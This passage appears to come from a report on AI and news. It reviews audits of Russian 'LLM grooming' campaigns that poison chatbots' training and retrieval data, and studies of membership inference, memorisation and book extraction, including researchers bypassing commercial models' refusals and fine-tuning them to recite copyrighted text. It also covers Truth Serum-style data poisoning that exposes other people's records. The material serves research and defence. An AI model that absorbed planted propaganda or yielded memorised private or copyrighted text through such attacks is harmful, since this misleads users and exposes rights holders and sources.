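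The sites attract almost no genuine traffic or social media following, as Riddle notes. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found the pages so awkward for human visitors that it suspected they were meant for another audience. In February 2025 it proposed the term "LLM grooming" for the mass production and duplication of false narratives to manipulate the output of large language models (LLMs). Its researchers were cautious about motive, writing only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Low readership fits their hypothesis, but it would also fit a cheap automated operation whose managers want to show their sponsors large article counts.

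### The leaked plans

Leaked files from a different operation provide more direct evidence of intent. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reported for Bloomberg on 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include a plan called Project 2026 for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks.

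According to a planning document for Germany dated 15 January 2026, 200,000 web pages had already been created. Its monthly targets were to edit 100 articles for search engines and to use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. For Armenia, the agency proposed to clone Wikipedia, track which pages drew the most readers and insert its own narratives there, including invented crimes by a leading politician. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which their host suspended two days after the country's June election.

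Most of the files carry no agency logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. Old internet address records also show that 42 websites visible in the agency's screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian server address.

The plans therefore show that a Kremlin contractor wanted to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded. "Train" is also ambiguous, because an outsider cannot train a commercial model directly. A monthly target makes more sense for search results, which can change within days, than for pretraining, which companies repeat much less often. Baker and Bengani do not mention the Pravda network, so the files offer little evidence of why anyone built it.

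### Two routes to the same false answer

Suppose a Pravda site claims that a mayoral candidate in Millgate's region has taken bribes, and Millgate's chatbot repeats the claim. The chatbot could have picked it up through training or retrieval. The term "LLM grooming" covers both routes, which has caused confusion. NewsGuard published an audit of chatbots in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presented the same audit as evidence about training data.

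Some observations can separate the two routes.

| Observation | If the model learned the claim in training | If the software retrieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search is off | The claim still appears | The claim disappears |
| The claim is newer than the training data | The model cannot have learned it | The claim can appear |
| Citations | The answer needs none | The answer usually links to a page |
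| The operator blocks the source | The answer stays much the same | The claim disappears, unless other pages carry it |
| The user changes language | The answer may change | The answer may change |
| Reliable coverage is thin | The claim is more likely to appear | The claim is more likely to appear |

A chatbot's answers can vary with the language of the question whether they draw on search results or training data. Retrieved claims should vary because a Russian query brings up Russian pages, but answers from a model's own knowledge vary too. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models built on the same base and fine-tuned for different language communities. The one adapted for Ukrainian users was least resistant to Russian war narratives when the question was in Russian. Such models do not search the web unless someone connects them to a search tool.

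Thin coverage of a topic also does not show whether a chatbot picked up propaganda from its training data or from search results. When a chatbot searches for a topic with little reliable material online, which researchers call a "data void", it may find only the propaganda. The experiments on rival companies suggest that planted training text also works best when few other pages address the question.

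Citations are more informative but not conclusive, because a chatbot can attach a link to a claim it learned in training, and it can also use a page without citing it.

### From a third to one in twenty

In an audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had spread, using innocent, leading and malicious versions of each question. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article.

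Because the network copies other people's material, a chatbot could have found the same claims elsewhere. Nine months earlier, NewsGuard had also got a figure of about a third when it tested chatbots on stories from a different Russian operation, a set of fake local news sites (Sadeghi, 2024). The result may therefore depend more on how chatbots handled obscure false claims in general than on anything the Pravda network did.

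Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and ran a smaller audit with open materials. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking for sources each time. They repeated each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

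The links depended heavily on the type of question.

| Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Three on familiar claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained the links better than grooming did, because successful grooming should also have affected the familiar topics. This is good evidence about retrieval but weaker evidence about training, where planted text on a familiar topic would have to compete with many accurate pages. Data voids and manipulation can also overlap, because a propagandist can fill a void deliberately. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely here, since the Pravda sites copy material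 on every subject instead of concentrating on neglected ones.

Their explanation also doesn't account for most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, supporting a false claim in 13.5% of its 104 answers, but it never cited a Pravda site. It could have drawn those answers from its training data or from pages it did not list, or it could have made them up. The study did not include a run with web search off, which would have helped to separate these causes.

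### Questions chosen for thin coverage

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates the disinformation risk of news sites, tested chatbots only on questions they were likely to answer badly. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), its researchers looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about these claims and analysed 128 answers from each. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

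"Repeated" includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. Multiplying these figures by each model's repetition rate gives the share of all its answers that stated the claim as fact, about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Over eight runs, Mistral sometimes confirmed the capture, sometimes reported Russia's claim with or without a warning, and sometimes found no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The claim dated from July 2026, so it was probably too recent to be in either model's training data. If every question was run eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16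 questions, and a different 16 could give a very different result.

GDI also tested a remedy on Claude by excluding 191 sites from its searches. Those sites appeared in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a benefit, but blocking known sites does not remove a claim that other pages have copied, and the wording of a question may also lead a model to agree.

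### The Latvian election

The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), examined which sources chatbots cited. The three researchers, at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, put 54 questions, each in Latvian, Russian and English, to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews. They collected 18,263 answers over ten weeks around Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026.

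Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that 34.6% of the Russian-language answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The influenced sources include the one cited most often, bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. If only state-owned sources count, the figures fall to 17.8%, 6.6% and 1.4%.

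The Pravda network supplied 44 of the 4,531 hostile citations, or 1%. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and other openly Russian institutions appeared far more often.

Several findings suggest that citations of hostile sources depend on how each company's software selects them. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers, while AI Overviews, also from Google, did so in 20%. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, which suggests a change to its search or filters. The overall rate did not rise as the vote approached, though it might have if a campaign had been flooding the web with new pages.

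The hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a shortage of reliable coverage is a poor explanation for these results. Claude cited Russia's election commission on how Latvia's electoral system works, although Latvian authorities publish the same information. Russian state outlets have produced Russian-language material on Latvia for decades, so a search in Russian finds plenty of it even when better sources exist.

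Jauns.lv's *Sārts brīdina* reports that in September 2026 the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, instead thought someone had most likely poisoned the models deliberately, partly because a test in another country had found no such influence. In the study published two months later, 20.9% of Russian-language answers about Sweden's election cited hostile sources, compared with at most 0.6% in each of four other languages. That pattern makes a campaign aimed specifically at Latvia less likely.

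An answer can cite a hostile source and still be accurate, and the answers to checkable factual questions mostly were. But only 42 of 773 answers that used selected Russian state outlets named the outlet in the text. The choice of source can also affect an answer's slant. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment on territorial disputes that retrieving a country's state media moved a model's answers towards that country's claims.

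### How the choice of questions sets the result

An audit's overall figure is a weighted average:

overall rate = (share of questions of type 1 × rate for type 1) + (share of type 2 × rate for type 2) + …

The share of answers that cite the Pravda network depends on which questions the auditor asks. If Alyukov and colleagues had asked only their three familiar questions, they would have reported that no answers cited the network. If they had asked the same chatbots only the five most specific questions on the same date, they would have reported 13%.

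The wording of a question, as well as its subject, affects which sources chatbots cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study from ISD, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, none of them Russian. The share of answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. In the Latvian study, 80% of answers cited a hostile source when the question was whether Russian speakers faced discrimination, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

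Auditors also count different things. Euronews (2026) describes a test of five models on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU sanctions. It found that 16.6% of answers treated the material in a way that could serve propaganda, for example by presenting it as part of a legitimate debate. This category is broader than stating a falsehood as fact and different from citing a state outlet.

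These choices can produce opposite headlines within a few months. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that chatbots did surprisingly well. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. An attack on a World Heritage Site probably gets more independent coverage than the invented capture of a village.

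These percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to receive propaganda. Researchers would need to know what people actually ask chatbots to estimate that. Alyukov and colleagues call on AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

### Half a million exposures a month

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate the number of answers that reach the public. For each EU country, it multiplies

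people who use chatbots for news × Ukraine's share of news interest × prompts per visit × 0.18

and adds up the results. The total is 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers a month.

The 0.18 is the share of answers in ISD's study that cited a Russian state-attributed source, whatever they said about it. Two-thirds of the study's questions were biased or worse, and only two links in its 300 answers led to the Pravda network. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the total.

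| Assumption | Answers a month |
|---|---|
| As published | 504,000 |
| Users ask only neutral questions (11% instead of 18%) | 308,000 |
| Each news user visits once a week instead of once a month | 2.2 million |
| Only answers with a Pravda link count (2 in 300) | 19,000 |

The estimate of Ukraine's share is even weaker. It comes from Google Trends, which compares the popularity of search topics but does not give their share of all searches. The estimate therefore depends on which other topics the researchers included, and adding more topics would lower it.

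The project calls its total a conservative baseline, mainly because it assumes one visit per person each month. That assumption probably does make the total too low, but the loaded questions raise it. Hundreds of thousands of answers a month citing Russian state sources is a plausible order of magnitude. The figure is far too high as a measure of LLM grooming, because nearly all the citations behind it came from outside the Pravda network.

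### What would show an effect through training

The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, far more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in experiments, but that backdoor used a trigger with no competing text. Some Pravda articles may still have passed developers' filters, for instance because deduplication may not remove translations of the same article.

To look for an effect, researchers could turn web search off and ask about false claims that appeared first, or only, on Pravda sites. They would also need similar claims that nobody had published, because a model may agree with a leading question about something it has never encountered. Finally, they would compare a model trained after the claims appeared with an earlier one from the same developer:

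effect = (P_after − C_after) − (P_before − C_before)

P is the share of answers that endorse the network's claims, and C is the share that endorse the invented controls. Suppose the later model endorsed 12% of the network's claims and 5% of the controls, and the earlier model endorsed 6% and 5%. P − C would be 7 percentage points for the later model and 1 for the earlier one, so the effect would be 6 percentage points. Other changes between the two models could still bias this figure, so researchers would want to repeat the test with several developers.

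*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to fully demonstrating influence through training. The researchers compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with CulturaX, an open training dataset. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. They then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them. Messing, a co-author, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

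To test cause and effect, the researchers gave the open model Llama 2 extra pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. The researchers looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking them political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects.

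Waight and colleagues stress that no single test is decisive and that they do not know how companies train their models. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional. A government that controls its press and publishes without a paywall can shape training data without targeting chatbots. Independent publishers may add to this advantage when they block crawlers. In the English web data that Li and colleagues examined, outlets under state editorial control supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages.

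Some developers already try to remove such text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filters against Russian state propaganda that cover the Pravda network's domains and screen Russian-language pages by topic. Blocking known government and news sites alone would have missed most of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media, because only 12% came from such sites.

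## Inferring what a text generator was trained on

Waight and colleagues looked for traces of a large body of state media in commercial models, but an attacker may want to know about a single document. Suppose a company suspects that an employee is passing internal memos to Millgate, and that Millgate has post-trained its chatbot on its reporters' source material. The company has copies of all its memos. If it can work out which ones the chatbot learned from, it is closer to finding the employee. A publisher that wants to know whether an AI company used its articles without permission faces the same technical problem.

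### A guessing game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe membership inference as a game with two players. One player trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training data (a member) or a fresh record from the same source (a non-member). The other player, the attacker, receives the record, queries the model and guesses which kind it is. An attacker who learns nothing from the model will be right half the time.

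The simplest strategy is to guess that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a chosen threshold. For a text, the loss is the average per token.

However, some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. A standard legal disclaimer will have a low loss in almost any language model. When Carlini and colleagues tried the loss test on an image classifier, the test was right about 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% had been in the training data.

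### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

The attacker needs to know what loss to expect on this particular record if the model had never seen it. Carlini and colleagues estimate this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to resemble the target model. Half of them have the record in their training data and half do not. Each group gives a range of scores for the record, which the attacker summarises as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, compares how well the two curves explain the target model's score, s:

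Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

N is the height of the bell curve at s. For a classifier, s is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, because this quantity follows a bell curve more closely than the loss does. For a language model, s can be the loss. The attacker guesses "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold.

An invented example shows the difference this makes. Both texts have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group of shadow models.

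| | Legal disclaimer | Poem in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss with the text in the training data | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Mean loss without it | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Loss in the target model | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 0.9 | about 22,000 |

A loss test with a threshold of 2 would classify the disclaimer as a member of the training set and the poem as a non-member. The likelihood ratio provides very strong evidence that the poem is a member and almost no evidence about the disclaimer.

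The attack takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many shadow models, although the attacker can use one set to test many records. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the records of interest, so the attacker can train them before knowing which records to test. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

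### Why the false positive rate matters

Suppose the company tests 10,000 memos, 100 of which are in the chatbot's training data. The table compares two tests it could use.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 5% | 2% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Members flagged | 5 | 2 |
| Non-members flagged | 99 | 1 |
| Share of flagged memos that are members | 5% | 67% |

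The second test finds fewer members but is far more useful, because the first buries its five correct results among 99 wrong ones. If m is the share of candidates that are members, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flagged records that are members = mT / (mT + (1 − m)F)

When members are rare, the false positive rate has to be much smaller than the true positive rate. A false positive rate of 5%, which some studies of language models report, would wrongly flag 495 memos, and each could direct suspicion at an innocent employee.

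Average accuracy doesn't measure whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can expose somebody. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less.

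By that standard, LiRA was much better than the loss test but still far from reliable on text. The researchers attacked a small GPT-2 language model they had trained for 20 passes over about half a million sentences. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 1.4% of the members, while the loss test found 0.1%, the same as guessing. If 1% of the candidates were members, about one in eight of the sentences LiRA flagged would be members.

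### Results on large language models

Training even one large language model is expensive, so researchers first tried tests that need no shadow models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five such tests on the Pythia models, which were trained on The Pile. One test divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size, to correct for repetitive text being easier to predict. Another subtracts a different language model's loss on the same text.

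The results are AUC values, which here measure the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. On The Pile as a whole, the best test reached 0.558 on the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters. No test exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, developers usually train on each text in a huge pretraining dataset about once, so a single text leaves little trace in the model. Second, texts inside and outside the training data overlap in wording. In biomedical papers outside the training data, an average of 41% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

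Membership can be hard to define. Changing a single token in a member usually made the tests classify it as a non-member. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase may keep the sensitive information in a text without matching the original. The company in the example could therefore get a negative result for a memo because its copy differed slightly from the version that reached Millgate.

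These results left open whether the tests were too weak or the models revealed too little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 shadow models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on datasets of up to 50 million texts. When the target model had gone through its training data once, as is typical, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

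An AUC near 0.7 still gives little confidence about any one text. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members were members, but so were half of all the texts in the experiment. If only 1% of all the texts had been members, about 2.4% of those flagged at the same threshold would have been members. Many verdicts also changed when the researchers retrained the model on the same texts in a different order.

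The most recent large comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar limit. The researchers ran 18 tests on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI has published these models' training data, so the researchers could check which texts it included. The best average AUC was 0.68. The compression test, one of the oldest and simplest, did as well as the best test that learned from known examples.

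The tests worked much better on some types of text than on others. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.86 on collections of mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. The average was 0.62 on ordinary web pages. On conversations between users and chatbots, it was 0.62 in one post-training dataset and 0.50 in another. Larger models were somewhat easier to attack, but the attacks' success barely rose between 13 and 32 billion parameters.

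### How the choice of non-members inflates scores

Some earlier studies reported much better results because their members and non-members differed in ways other than whether the model had trained on them. They commonly used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles from after the model's training as non-members. When Duan and colleagues did this with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the AUC of their best test on Wikipedia rose from 0.579 to 0.796 for the same model.

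The newer articles mentioned new people and events, so they shared fewer phrases with the training data and had higher losses. The test was therefore partly measuring an article's age. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed the problem more directly, with simple classifiers that used only the texts and never queried a model, yet separated members from non-members better than published attacks did.

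Shi and colleagues tried to remove such clues by matching the two groups on text quality, date and vocabulary where possible. As a check, they trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it did no better than guessing. When they used mismatched members instead, the tests' AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the loss test's AUC by 0.29 but lowered the compression test's by 0.31.

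This matters to publishers who want to use membership inference as evidence. A difference in loss between Millgate's 2023 and 2026 articles would prove little. Unpublished drafts from 2023 would be better non-members, but they may contain errors that an editor would have removed.

A publisher that plans ahead could choose at random which version of a sentence to publish. Millgate could write two versions of an unimportant sentence in each of 100 articles, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other private. It could later measure the suspect model's loss on both versions. If the model had learned nothing from the articles, the published version should have the lower loss about 50 times, and the probability of 63 or more would be below 1%. A count that high would be good evidence that the developer used some of the articles, though it would not show which ones. To measure the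 loss, Millgate would need token probabilities from the developer, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Memorisation and verbatim recovery

A chatbot reciting an article is more direct evidence that it was trained on that article than any difference in loss. Researchers distinguish memorisation, where the model's weights encode a particular piece of training data, from extraction, where someone gets the model to reproduce it. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

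A successful membership test does not mean that extraction will succeed. Hayes and colleagues tried to recover the 713 members that LiRA had correctly ranked among its top 1,000. A 90% chance of recovering even the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

The usual measurement, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), starts with 100 tokens of known training text. Researchers give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words. But a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

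P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if every token has a probability of 90%, P is only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if P was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. To check this threshold, they tested Llama models on a novel published after the models were trained. Except for the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had a P of less than a trillionth of the threshold.

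They moved this 100-token window through 200 books in small steps and tested 14 models whose weights are public. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. The table shows how much of two books lay in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
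| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole text. A low average, even if accurate, therefore doesn't show whether a model has memorised a particular author's book.

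Repetition probably explains part of the difference, since people quote and copy popular books across the web. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) reports a weak version of the same pattern in news. A model that recommends articles by writing their headlines was more likely to reproduce headlines that recurred often in its data, with a correlation of 0.30.

Copies elsewhere also make it harder to identify the source of a memorised passage. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages in one of the Books3 titles, but these were famous quotations, including lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. If a chatbot recites a paragraph from a Millgate article, the developer may have got it from another site that quoted the article.

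### Books and news from commercial models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and some also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards in four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models complied, while the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

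The researchers counted a match only if it was nearly exact and at least 100 words long. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the cost of the requests to continue the text.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Cost | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
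| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The table is not a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text from it when they started again at each chapter. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments still recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, they used a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none of the models could continue it.

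These figures show that a refusal is poor evidence that a model has not memorised a text. They do not describe today's chatbots, because the companies have since released newer models.

Fine-tuning can also make a chatbot recite training text that it normally would not. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. The altered model reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised during its original training.

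### A dispute over short matches

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to recover books on a larger scale. They trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words.

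Cooper, who co-wrote both of the earlier book studies, accepts the long passages as real extraction but rejects the headline percentage. That percentage counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can easily occur by chance. The summaries also followed the order of the original and could contain clues to its wording. Liu and colleagues removed exact five-word overlaps with the prompt, but this would not remove subtler clues.

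Their own breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the models covered an average of 48.5% of each book. Of that covered text, 76.6% was in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% in matches of 50 words or more. Multiplying 48.5% by 5.6% puts about 2.7% of the text in these longer matches. Yet the same measure reached 68.9% for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, so some books still count as largely memorised under the longer standard.

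Clues in the summaries cannot easily explain the whole effect. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered an average of only 7.4% of each book when given the same kind of prompt. In a separate test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels led to many long matches, while fine-tuning on invented stories led to almost none. This suggests that the models were recalling text, but a similar test on books published after their training would better measure how much text matches by chance.

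### Memorisation in court

The dispute matters beyond computer science. Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the study in copyright cases.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two US courts held that training language models on copyrighted books can be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, although both rulings set limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not produced convincing evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books.

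Better technical evidence might not have helped with one plaintiff's book, *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey. Kadrey's novel is the barely memorised book in the table above, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found less than 0.4% of it in every model they tested. They argue that such differences between books make it harder for authors to sue as a group, since memorisation of *Harry Potter* doesn't show that a model memorised another writer's work.

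A German court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a music-rights society, that both the text a model outputs and the text memorised in its weights can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. If a court treats a model as an infringing copy, the remedy could in principle include destroying it, as courts have ordered for pirated DVDs.

Rights holders need different evidence for different claims. Membership inference can suggest that a developer trained a model on a work, but this may not be enough where training is fair use. Extraction can show that the model contains a copy of the work. Neither shows that readers would use the chatbot instead of buying the book or newspaper, which is a separate question in US law.

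### A newsroom's own models

A publisher can also be the target. If Millgate post-trains its chatbot on its published archive, an attacker who identifies an article as part of the training data learns little that Millgate would want to hide. But a positive result could reveal that Millgate was working on a story if the training data included unpublished drafts, or put someone at risk if it included source material such as the memos.

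Post-training may leave stronger traces than pretraining because the datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model once on a full dataset, LiRA's AUC was 0.620. When they trained it twice on half of the dataset, for the same amount of training, the AUC rose to 0.744. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, the extra passes did not increase the number of members LiRA could identify at very low false positive rates, so the risk to any one source may have grown less than the AUC suggests.

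Millgate could monitor the risk by keeping some documents out of training and dividing the average loss on them by the average loss on the training documents. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between this ratio and LiRA's success. A ratio close to 1 would be reassuring about the average document, but a few unusual ones, such as a memo full of rare names, could still be at risk. Carlini and colleagues' work suggests that such outliers can be much easier to identify.

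### Planted data that exposes other records

Unlike the attacks described so far, those in *Truth Serum* (2022) change the training data. The attacker combines inference with poisoning by planting examples that make a model reveal more about other people's records. One method is to plant mislabeled copies of the target record.

The k/N formula for Millgate's comment filter shows why this can work. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the training data still includes a deleted comment that Millgate had labelled "acceptable". The comment contains a phrase that appears nowhere else. The attacker posts three comments with the same phrase, gets them labelled "abusive", and waits for the filter to retrain.

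| | Examples with the phrase | Score | New comment with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted comment still in the data | 3 of 4 abusive | 0.75 | Visible |
| Deleted comment gone | 3 of 3 abusive | 1.00 | Hidden |

The attacker then posts a test comment and sees whether it appears. Without the planted examples, the filter would probably show the test comment whether or not the deleted comment was in its training data. With them, the deleted comment is the only evidence against the attacker's label, so its presence in the training data changes whether the test comment appears. A real filter also uses the other words in a comment, which would make the difference less clear.

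An attacker who can influence a text generator's training data may be able to do something similar. Millgate's chatbot learns from conversations that readers mark as helpful, so a reader could try to plant text in its training data to find out what another reader had told it.

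## What moderation and recommendation systems reveal about people

Attackers usually target a text generator to learn about a text, but they more often target a recommender or moderation filter to learn whether it has data on a particular person, or what that person read, liked or reported. A click may be sensitive even when the article is public, for instance if a colleague could find out that a Millgate reader had opened five articles about living with HIV.

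These systems also give attackers less information. A recommender shows a ranked list, and a filter may show only whether a post stays up. An outsider therefore can't measure the model's loss on a record, which many tests on language models rely on.

### What changing lists give away

Many sites publish lists such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought", which combine many people's choices without naming anyone. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that outsiders who watched these lists change could still infer what individuals had bought or read.

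The attacker starts with a few items from the target's history, perhaps ones the target has reviewed publicly, and monitors their related-items lists. When the target buys something new, the recommender links it to everything else in their history. The new item may then appear or rise in several of the monitored lists at once.

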